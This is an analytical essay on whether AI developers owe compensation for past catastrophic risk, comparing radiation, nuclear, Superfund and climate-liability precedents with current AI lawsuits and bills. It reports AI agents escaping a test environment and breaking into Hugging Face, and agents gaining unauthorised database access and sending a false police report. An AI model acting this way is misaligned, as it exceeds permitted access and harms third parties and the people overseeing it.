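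Before the revival, officials had approved 27,309 claims from people downwind, worth about $1.37 billion, and refused 5,310, according to the Justice Department's *Awards to Date 12/18/2025* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) reported over $3.3 billion in total awards by August 2026, including those to uranium workers and others. In November the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had approved more than 14,000 of the 67,000 claims filed since the revival, for just over $1 billion. If all 67,000 were approved at the same average award, they would cost about $4.8 billion. Cordova told KRWG that Congress had set aside $5 billion, and people can apply until the end of 2027.

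The money comes from the Treasury, so people downwind help fund their own compensation through their taxes. In the amended *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025), the U.S. Congress still apologises on behalf of the nation and calls the payments "partial restitution" for burdens that recipients bore for everyone else's benefit. This reasoning resembles Shue's. But someone who lived in New Mexico through every test and stayed healthy gets no money, and nearly everyone Larkfield exposed last year is in the same position.

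### Nuclear power: deciding who pays before an accident

Congress decided who would pay for accidents at civilian reactors before any had happened. In the 1950s companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance and capped what they could owe beyond it. Congress has renewed it several times, most recently until 2065.

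Each US reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all US reactor operators must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to find a way to compensate the remaining victims but has not set aside money for this. Victims must show that the accident injured them, but after a serious release of radiation, operators cannot defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care.

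The most serious test so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released very little radiation. Insurers spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. They covered living expenses for families who left the area, and a settlement compensated local people and businesses for economic losses. About 2,000 residents who blamed the accident for their illnesses eventually lost in court, largely because they could not show they had received a high enough dose.

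Three Mile Island resembles Larkfield's release more than most of the other cases here do, because the public largely escaped harm by luck. Compensation went to people who had spent or lost something because of the danger. Nearby residents who did not evacuate or miss work received nothing for the risk.

Copying the liability cap would be a mistake for AI. If Larkfield had $16 billion of cover and a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected payout would be $32 million, and the public would still bear $1.97 billion of expected loss. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, partly because victims might get more from a guaranteed fund than from suing a bankrupt utility. This is a good argument for the fund, but legislators could require one without capping what companies owe.

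The Price-Anderson Act does not provide compensation for past risk. Operators may have to pay after an accident at another operator's reactor, but they accepted that duty when they took their licences.

### Toxic waste: billing companies for what was once legal

In the late 1970s, families in the Love Canal neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, learned they lived beside about 20,000 tons of chemical waste that a company had buried in the 1940s and early 1950s. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste no matter when they dumped it.

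The government can bill a toxic waste site's present owner, its owner at the time of the dumping, companies that sent waste there and hauliers who chose the site. Officials must show that hazardous substances have escaped or threaten to escape, and that dealing with them cost money. They do not have to show that anyone was careless or broke a law. If the damage cannot be divided, one company may have to pay for all of it and then seek the others' shares from them. Where no solvent company remains, the government pays for the cleanup with public money and taxes on chemicals and petroleum.

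Superfund pays for clean-up but not for illness, so sick neighbours have to sue separately. The threat of a leak is enough to make a company liable, so it can owe millions for a danger it created decades ago that has hurt nobody. That makes Superfund the closest precedent for charging AI developers for past risk, but it only covers dangers that took some work to remove. If drums sat in a field for 20 years without leaking and someone then took them away at no cost to the government, the company owes nothing.

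An AI version would make Larkfield pay to deal with any danger its old model still posed. If the company had published the model's weights, it might have to fund defences against criminals who use them. If the danger had passed, Larkfield would owe nothing.

The economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found in 2011 that Superfund clean-ups reduced birth defects among babies born nearby by roughly 20 to 25 percent. But progress has been slow. By 2025 the government had removed only about 460 of some 1,800 sites from its priorities list.

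The law has also been expensive to run. Jan Paul Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the RAND Corporation reported in 1992 that insurers spent 88 percent of their Superfund money on lawyers and other transaction costs, compared with 21 percent for very large industrial companies. Insurers and their customers often disputed whether old policies covered a liability that nobody had foreseen. A retroactive charge on AI developers could start similar disputes, because many insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it.

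Many companies thought the law unfair because they had followed the rules of their day. Small contributors had a particularly strong complaint, because large companies that faced an entire cleanup bill looked for anyone who could share it. In one case, they pursued a restaurant owner in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, whose kitchen waste had gone to the landfill. Congress exempted many very small contributors in 2002.

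The best argument for billing companies retroactively is that somebody has to pay for the clean-up, and a company that saved money by burying its waste cheaply has a weaker case for being spared than a taxpayer who had nothing to do with it. But this argument only works when there is a cost that somebody must bear. If the risk from Larkfield's old model has passed, there is no such cost, so sparing Larkfield doesn't shift a bill to taxpayers.

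### When American courts accept charges for past conduct

The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment but leaves more room for laws that require payment retroactively. In Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co. (1976), mine operators challenged a law that made them pay benefits to miners disabled by black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. The law covered miners who had left the industry before Congress passed it. If a miner with the disease had worked underground for at least ten years, the law presumed that mining had caused it, but the operator could try to prove otherwise.

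The Supreme Court upheld the law, even though the operators might not have known about the danger and might have relied on the law as it stood. The Court held that it was reasonable to spread the cost of the miners' disabilities to those who had profited from their work. But the justices would have hesitated to approve a retroactive charge that rested on deterrence or blame. This reasoning is close to Shue's, because the Court treated payment as a fair division of costs.

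Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel (1998) shows that courts limit how far a legislature can go in charging companies for past conduct. A 1992 law required companies to pay for retired miners' health care, and officials made Eastern responsible for about 1,000 people who had worked for it before 1966. Eastern had moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965 and later sold the subsidiary. Eastern expected to owe between $50 million and $100 million under the law.

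Five of the nine justices found the charge unconstitutional but disagreed about why. Four considered it a taking of property because it put a severe burden on a few companies that could not have anticipated it, and the burden was out of proportion to their part in the problem. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought a law reaching so far back violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. Lower courts have since continued to uphold Superfund.

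Larkfield would have fewer grounds for complaint than Eastern. It released its model last year, not three decades ago, and it knew about the danger. An $800 million charge would equal what it saved by skipping the safeguard. In 1994 the Supreme Court also upheld a tax change that applied retroactively to about the previous 14 months.

However, the coal cases concerned people who were ill or needed medical care, and Congress was choosing who would pay for their support. If Larkfield's risk did no harm and has passed, the government would have to justify the charge as taking back an unfair gain, which is closer to the argument from blame that made the justices uneasy in 1976. A one-off tax on last year's AI profits that did not mention wrongdoing might be safer in court, but it would no longer be compensation for risk.

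Retroactive laws also give politicians an easy way to punish companies they dislike. The Supreme Court warned in Landgraf v. USI Film Products (1994) that political pressure may tempt legislators to use such laws against unpopular groups. This concern is serious for AI because a few famous companies would pay, and public opinion of them could change quickly. Legislators could make such abuse less likely by writing one rule for all developers and tying the charge to precautions that a careful company would have taken. They could also limit how far back the rule applies, so that companies pay only for decisions made when the danger was reasonably clear.

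### New York bills the oil companies

New York's Climate Change Superfund Act of 2024 applied the toxic-waste model to greenhouse gases. It covered fossil fuel companies that were each responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions between 2000 and 2024, counting their extraction and refining worldwide. Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act* that the companies together were to pay $75 billion, at $3 billion a year for 25 years, for projects to protect the state from climate change. A company with 4 percent of the group's emissions would have owed $3 billion in total. The state did not have to prove that a company had been careless or link it to a particular flood.

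Judge Brenda Sannes struck down New York's law on 31 August 2026 in a case brought by 22 states and several industry groups. Judge P. Kevin Castel did the same on 23 September in a case brought by the federal government. Both held that federal law preempts, or overrides, the state's law. New York appealed against both decisions on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York’s Climate Change* (2026).

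New York had argued that it was only seeking payment for past emissions, not limiting future ones. Dechert's *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026) explains that Sannes found this made no difference, because domestic emissions were a federal matter and an appeals court had already rejected a similar claim by New York City in 2021. Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026) reports that Castel thought strict liability for worldwide emissions amounted to regulating them.

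Even a bill for past emissions can affect future emissions if companies expect another bill, and a state that can charge for emissions worldwide has some influence over national energy policy. The judges were deciding which government could act, not whether the charge was fair. According to Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026), Sannes left open the claims that the law violated due process, took property and imposed excessive fines.

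The rulings therefore have little bearing on whether Congress could charge AI developers for past releases, but they matter more for states that want to do so. Congress has passed no equivalent of the Clean Air Act for frontier AI, so developers would have a weaker argument for preemption today. That could change if Congress gave a federal agency sole authority over AI, even if the agency rarely used it. The Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its main finding on the dangers of greenhouse gases in February 2026, but Sannes held that this did not free New York to act (Sidley, *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act*, 2026). She also held that billing foreign producers would intrude on foreign affairs, and a state that tried to bill a Chinese AI developer would face the same objection.

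Vermont passed a similar law in 2024, and it remains in force while a federal court considers a challenge from two business groups. According to Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026), state senator Anne Watson, who co-sponsored the law, is hopeful, and supporters expected a decision in autumn 2026. But the law's prospects look poor, because Vermont falls under the same appeals court as New York.

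Legislators support these laws for different reasons. Josh Elliott, a Connecticut legislator, told Mother Jones that polluters should bear "the costs of externalities", while the Minnesota legislator Athena Hollins asked whether taxpayers or billionaires would pay for infrastructure. Hollins's question is about who can afford to pay, and that reasoning might apply as well to an oil company that had just started drilling as to one with a century of emissions. A vote for a climate superfund is therefore only weak evidence that a legislator thinks companies must make up for an unfair advantage.

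### Boulder asks the companies to internalise past costs

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. They accused the companies of misleading the public about climate change while profiting from fossil fuels, and want them to pay for past and future costs such as infrastructure repairs and emergency management. Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid to toss Boulder’s* (2026) reports that the companies deny wrongdoing. Boulder has received nothing so far because no jury has heard the case.

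The US Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026 about whether federal law blocks such claims. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, warned that about 90,000 municipalities could set energy policy by asking juries for catastrophic damages. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, answered that the suit would make the companies cover part of the harm, and so "internalize a portion of the costs of their activities", but was not an attempt to reduce emissions (Aspen Public Radio, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case as Trump administration urges court to*).

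Economists usually want companies to internalise costs so that they make better decisions, but Russell also applied the word to past damage. His usage fits the economic one only if the companies could have expected at the time that they would have to pay. Otherwise, a judgment now would just move the loss from Boulder's taxpayers to the companies' shareholders.

Russell had a legal reason to deny that the suit aimed to reduce emissions, because a court could treat an attempt to reduce them as regulation. According to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Boulder Urges the Supreme Court to Reject Big Oil's Impatient, Speculative, and*, Boulder's written argument compared any indirect effect on demand with that of taxes on coal extraction and gasoline sales. Some liberal justices were still unsure that damages would differ much in practice from an order to cut emissions.

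The Supreme Court had not yet decided Boulder's case on 20 November, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) discussed the decision's possible effects. The Associated Press reported that key justices had seemed wary of so much litigation but torn over the legal questions (*U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments’ climate change lawsuits against oil and*, 2026). The Court might also find that it does not yet have jurisdiction. Because Justice Samuel Alito withdrew, the Court could split 4–4, which would allow Boulder's lawsuit to continue.

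### Claims between countries

Most of the people Larkfield put at risk live outside its home country, and national schemes rarely pay foreigners. Climate diplomacy offers two very different ways to handle such claims.

In 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for "loss and damage", meaning climate harm that countries have not managed to prevent or adapt to, but agreed that it would not involve liability or compensation. Governments choose how much to contribute. Developing countries can apply for help with damage that past emissions contributed to, without having to prove who caused it. By late 2025 pledges came to less than $800 million, while New York State had sought $3 billion a year for itself. The fund had only just invited its first applications, for a total of $250 million.

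AI developers would probably agree more readily to a fund if contributing did not imply wrongdoing. The disadvantage is that donors decide how much to give, as Anthropic did with its gift of stock. Such a fund could help people after an AI disaster, but it would not establish what a developer owed.

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, said in an advisory opinion in July 2025 that countries have a legal duty to take proper care to protect the climate, which includes regulating private companies. It said a country that breaches this duty may owe full reparation if there is a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and an injury. The opinion is not binding, and the judges did not decide what any particular country owed.

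A government could try a similar argument against a country that failed to regulate its AI developers. Reparation can mean restoring what someone lost, paying compensation or giving "satisfaction", such as a formal apology. If the danger had passed without injury, there would be nothing to restore and no loss to compensate. An apology might still be appropriate, particularly if imposing a risk can injure people's dignity, as philosophers such as Placani think.

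### People who were exposed but not ill

Some claimants have sought compensation for exposure itself. In Ayers v. Township of Jackson (1987), 339 people in New Jersey sued because a town landfill had contaminated the well water they drank. The state's Supreme Court refused to compensate them for a higher risk of disease that nobody had been able to quantify. But it upheld about $8.2 million for regular medical tests, because the contamination had made the tests necessary.

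The US Supreme Court was less generous in Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley (1997). Michael Buckley, a railway pipefitter, had worked in asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years but had no symptoms. The Court refused him both damages for his fear of cancer and a lump sum for future check-ups.

When courts award healthy people compensation for exposure, it tends to cover something they reasonably have to do about it. The nearest equivalent for AI might be the cost of checking orders for synthetic DNA, or of repairing software that a new model can attack. Governments and companies pay most of these costs, so most of the money would go to them and very little to the other people Larkfield exposed.

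Applying each precedent to Larkfield's old model shows how much depends on whether the danger continues:

| Precedent | If the danger passed and cost nobody anything | If the old model is still dangerous but has hurt nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation Exposure Compensation Act | Nothing | Nothing |
| Price-Anderson Act | Nothing | Insurance against future accidents |
| Superfund | Nothing | The cost of removing the danger |
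| New York's climate law | Nothing, if no protection is needed | A share of the cost of protecting the public |
| Loss and damage fund | Whatever it volunteers | Whatever it volunteers |

In some respects, AI developers would be easier to charge than the companies in these cases, because there are only a few developers and their releases are recent. But radiation gave people cancer, chemicals got into the soil and greenhouse gases warmed the planet, while the catastrophe that Larkfield risked never happened.

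Despite its trouble in court, New York's law is the most useful model for applying Shue's principle to AI. It divided future protection costs according to past conduct, so an old oil company would have paid while a new one paid nothing. A similar AI law could charge Larkfield more than the newcomer for defences that Larkfield's release last year had made necessary. Charging Larkfield more even if its release had created no such need would go further than any of these schemes.

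## AI lawsuits and bills: what redress they seek

An American who sued Larkfield for 25 cents, the price of last year's risk, would probably lose in federal court before the court considered the odds of a catastrophe. The obstacle is the US Supreme Court's decision in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), reproduced on FindLaw. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had marked thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because they shared a first and last name with someone on a government list. Of the 8,185 people in the lawsuit, TransUnion had sent the alerts about 1,853 to other businesses and kept the alerts about the other 6,332 in its own files. A jury awarded all of them the same amount, more than $7,300 each.

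By five votes to four, the Court held that the 6,332 could not claim damages, because their risk had never turned into harm. It gave an example close to Beth and Adam's, in which a woman drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver who is swerving across the lanes. Because she arrives safely, she has no grounds to sue. The Court also noted that many of the 6,332 would first learn of their supposed injury when they received a cheque for it. The same would be true of most of the people Larkfield exposed.

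Congress could not remove this obstacle by giving everyone a legal right to 25 cents, because the Court held that breaking a law does not by itself cause concrete harm. But the ruling limits only private claims in federal court, so the government could still collect the $2 billion itself as a tax or penalty. People without a concrete injury may also sue in state court, according to *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP.

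### Why an order is easier to get than money

British judges have also ruled against people who were exposed but not ill. Breathing in asbestos can leave pleural plaques, patches of thickened tissue on the lining of the lungs, which rarely cause symptoms and do not turn into cancer. English courts had compensated people with plaques for about 20 years when the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled in Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co (2007) that they had suffered no damage. The claimants also faced a risk of future disease and were understandably anxious, but the judges decided that they could not sue over the plaques, the risk or the anxiety, either separately or together.

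The Scottish Parliament disagreed, and in 2009 passed a law that treated plaques as an injury, even for people who had breathed in the dust decades earlier. In England, the government paid £5,000 each to people who had begun claims before the ruling. Both measures required a physical change in the claimant's body, so a colleague who had worked in the same dust but had no plaques got nothing. Larkfield's release caused no physical change in anyone.

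In 1997, the US Supreme Court refused damages to Michael Buckley, a healthy railway worker. When courts do award money to healthy people, as in the New Jersey well-water case, it usually pays for medical tests.

A claimant can more easily base a claim on risk alone when seeking an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, than when seeking damages. Under the TransUnion ruling, people may seek an order to prevent harm if the danger is substantial and imminent enough. Suppose a man stores explosives next to your house, with a one in ten chance of doing $100,000 of damage. A judge can order him to remove them without deciding whether you have already lost $10,000. If you want damages instead, the judge can set them more accurately by waiting to see whether the house blows up, but by then an injunction would be useless.

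Conversely, in City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. A court might therefore stop Larkfield from releasing a successor system, but neither remedy is available for last year's release, because it is too late to prevent the danger and nobody has suffered a loss that damages could cover.

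### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence in a California court. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or releasing systems more capable than the best they had on that date. They also want it to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

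Nagle, in *Just the Docs*, notes that the suit makes a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. This law lets people ask a court to stop business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- using AI systems to improve themselves recursively;
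- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The nonprofits argue that these practices create a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or the use of property. They also rely on California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). They expect the companies to blame the models, and cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

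The nonprofits offer two kinds of evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with alleged acts by AI agents, such as gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes warnings from the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go really badly. The incidents are good evidence that developers do not fully control their systems, but the damage was small. The warnings of enormous damage are mostly forecasts about AI in general, not about the next model that any one company plans to release. The nonprofits need to connect the incidents to the warnings, because a judge who has to find a serious and fairly immediate danger may not accept a chief executive's guess about the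 coming decades.

California courts also weigh the harm from an alleged nuisance against the social value of the activity. The companies will probably argue that their models do much good. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already written in August that past technologies brought more people prosperity, health and freedom. The companies could add that a policy of promoting safe frontier AI implies that somebody will keep developing it.

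Other people have tried or considered similar lawsuits. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident says he asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show it had the safety measures it had itself called for. Two months before the nonprofits filed their case, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe. Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' case, and Bot Mutiny found no formal response from any of the companies by the following day.

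### Why the nonprofits ask for a halt

The nonprofits do not ask the companies to pay anyone for the risk they have already created. This is partly because the nonprofits sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to obtain an injunction or restitution (the return of their own money or property) but not damages.

The California Supreme Court applied this limit strictly in Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp. (2003). Korea Supply stood to earn a commission of more than $30 million if its client won a military contract. It alleged that the client's competitor had won the contract through bribery, and asked for the competitor's profits. The court refused because the profits had never belonged to Korea Supply. The public has never owned Larkfield's $5 billion either, so nobody could use this law to make Larkfield give it up, even if a judge ruled the release unlawful.

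Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers from AI, according to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News. Hayes, in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI*, quotes their description of "near-daily crises". The injury they claim is the cost of responding to danger, like the cost of the tests in New Jersey, rather than the exposure itself.

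The nonprofits' claim has a better chance in a California court than in a federal one. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a medical association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy. A year later the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from groups of doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone. But even if the nonprofits can sue, they cannot recover what they spent, because the money went to their own staff and suppliers and the AI companies have none of it to return.

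The nonprofits also want preventive action, which money would not give them. In a press release published as Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, they argue that a court should act before an AI system kills large numbers of people. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants a freeze until the technology is under control and Americans have "a say and a stake in its future". The "say" is a demand for consent, and the "stake" sounds more like a share of the profits than compensation. A payment might even hurt their cause if the companies treated it as a fee for continuing, as the parents in Haifa seem to have treated the fine.

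The lawsuit is not evidence that the nonprofits think developers owe nothing for the past, because a plaintiff can ask a court to prevent future harm and still believe that compensation is owed for what has already happened. It is not evidence for the restorative answer either.

Even a complete victory would leave a lot of risk in place. The order would cover only more capable systems, so the companies could keep selling today's models, including any that are already dangerous. Developers elsewhere could also catch up. But an order against all five companies would prevent each from using the other four as an excuse, which a payment for past risk would not do.

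A temporary freeze could cost the nonprofits a great deal. California judges who grant an injunction before trial normally require the plaintiffs to guarantee that they will cover the defendants' losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a freeze cost the five companies $1 billion a month, a year's delay would cost $12 billion, far more than the four nonprofits could guarantee. A judge could set a much smaller sum, but the nonprofits would still have to risk money to try to prevent a danger that the companies are accused of creating.

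### States and injured users

State governments can ask for penalties without showing that they lost anything. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models share human values.

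Florida sued OpenAI in June. It accuses the company of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is, and of harming children by giving information to school shooters, offering guidance on self-harm and getting young users addicted. In September it asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until the models had more safeguards. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, so the pause was voluntary and OpenAI could end it. Even so, Florida may have obtained more from filing the request than the nonprofits would get from months of litigation.

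The eight states seek the money because of injuries they say have already happened, and the order because of dangers that may come. Neither remedy covers a past danger that hurt nobody. Still, the states' approach shows how a government could avoid the TransUnion problem. A state legislature could make it an offence to release a frontier model without reasonable precautions, and set a penalty for each release. The state's lawyers would then not have to find an injured person. But a penalty for releases before the law passed would look like retroactive punishment, which American courts view with much more suspicion than a retroactive charge.

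Injured users and their families have more conventional claims. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, describe seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped several such cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* lists another case from May, in which parents blame ChatGPT's medical advice for their son's death from an overdose. These plaintiffs want OpenAI to redress particular losses, so both the restorative and the forward-looking answers would support them if they prove their claims. They also chose to use the product, or are related to someone who did, unlike the third parties who bear most of the catastrophic risk.

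AI companies have paid for some past conduct without anyone proving a financial loss. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. American copyright owners can often seek damages within a range set by law instead of proving what they lost. Levy reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* that one group of writers thought $3,000 far too little and sued separately, since a jury can award up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement.

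Like the neighbour in the Kentucky cave case, the writers own something that the law already recognises as theirs. To give people an equally strong claim over exposure to catastrophic risk, legislators would have to create a comparable right, and federal courts might still refuse to award damages for violating it. The copyright settlement makes it harder to argue that payment for past conduct would be unworkable for AI companies, but it does not show that they owe anything for risk.

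### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Unlike Larkfield's release, this incident had an identifiable victim. According to the nonprofits' complaint, OpenAI did not discover the incident until days later. OpenAI later called it a "warning shot".

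The known harm was the intrusion itself. Even if an intruder destroys nothing, the victim initially bears the cost of finding out what the intruder reached and closing the gaps. US law on computer hacking lets victims sue for such costs once they reach $5,000 in a year. But it covers people who intentionally gain access without permission, and OpenAI could reply that nobody there intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. California's rule against blaming an autonomous AI would not establish that intent. Hugging Face would have a simpler claim for negligence if it could show that OpenAI had failed to isolate the test properly. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that some security analysts believe it had.

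Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power instead of suing (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). He wanted it to help the Hugging Face community strengthen its cyber defences. He also wanted OpenAI to release complete records of what the agents had done, so that independent researchers could study them. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand. A spokesperson confirmed that the two sides had met, and said OpenAI planned to publish a technical report after its review.

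Delangue's proposal is closer to Shue's remedy than to ordinary damages, because OpenAI would pay for future protection after creating a danger. If the break-in cost Hugging Face $2 million, damages would cover that amount, and the other $98 million of the proposed $100 million would need a different justification. Delangue argued that an unprecedented event deserved an unprecedented response, but that does not explain why the figure should be $100 million rather than $10 million or $1 billion. The proposal also resembles Weil's idea of using small accidents to charge for larger risks, but Weil would calculate the sum from the catastrophe that the accident suggested was possible.

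The records might be worth more to the public than the computing power, because they could show other companies how the agents got out and help investigators decide how close the incident came to something worse. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in. If OpenAI privately paid Hugging Face to stay silent, that might satisfy Hugging Face but leave everyone else exposed to the same weakness.

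### What the bills would change

The legal scholar Ryan Calo told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable if judges consider AI socially useful. Victims would otherwise have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and standards for all of these are still developing. Anat Lior, another legal scholar, thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened. If a driverless car runs a red light, a judge does not need to understand its software to find fault. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers might be a similar case, though its developer could argue that careful testing would not have revealed the problem.

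Legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers under federal product liability law. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI system. But Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information.

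The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, is closer to the Hugging Face case. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so it is poorly suited to dealing with models that companies have already released.

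A law can apply to past conduct by covering every lawsuit filed after it passes. American courts presume that a new liability law does not do this unless Congress clearly says so. But even a retroactive version of the SAFE AI Act's liability rule would not cover Larkfield's old model, because the model did nothing to a third party. Making the rule retroactive would help people who have already suffered harm, such as Hugging Face's owners, but not people who were only at risk.

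The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. They don't have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. Larkfield's successor would fall under these rules if it went on sale in Europe next year, but last year's model would fall under the older ones.

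Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for data they use professionally, so it would not have helped Hugging Face even if the break-in had happened later. It also gives no one a claim for risk alone. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI under ordinary fault rules, but abandoned it in 2025.

Stricter liability does little for victims if the company can't pay damages, unless the law also requires insurance or some other fund. The European directive does not require companies to carry insurance, but it lets governments set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent. Insurers would probably charge more to cover Larkfield's successor once victims could win lawsuits more easily. That increase is an advantage for someone who wants developers to bear the cost of future risks, provided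 that safer models get a discount.

### Public funds and AI dividends

Politicians and AI companies have also proposed payments that do not require anyone to win a lawsuit. In May 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of an AI model, for the government to redistribute. At that rate, the tax on Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would have been about $1 billion. Amodei suggested the tax in case AI eliminates many jobs, as a way to share the gains and help people who lose out. Developers with equal revenue would pay the same amount, regardless of how careful they were.

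In September 2025 Senator Mark Kelly proposed an AI Horizon Fund, which AI companies would pay into and the government would spend on needs such as worker training and infrastructure. Kelly wants the companies to help with the disruption they cause, but he mostly means lost jobs and expensive electricity, not the danger of a catastrophe. A worker who lost a job last year might see retraining as compensation, while the fund's supporters could equally call it aid or an investment in the economy.

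In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, a form of profit-sharing that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces. The best-known example of such a fund is in Alaska, where the state invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend. The dividend does not compensate residents for the dangers of drilling, and they would receive the same amount after a year without a spill. A public fund might still make people more willing to accept a risky industry, but in the experiments on nuclear waste, paying people did not reliably win their support.

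Companies can also give money away. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. Some of this money could reduce the danger from existing models, so it might benefit the public more than a dividend of a few dollars per person. But the foundation chooses the projects and presents the money as philanthropy. If OpenAI owed the public for past risk, such a gift could be a sensible way to pay, provided someone outside the company decided how much it owed and whether the gift counted towards that debt.

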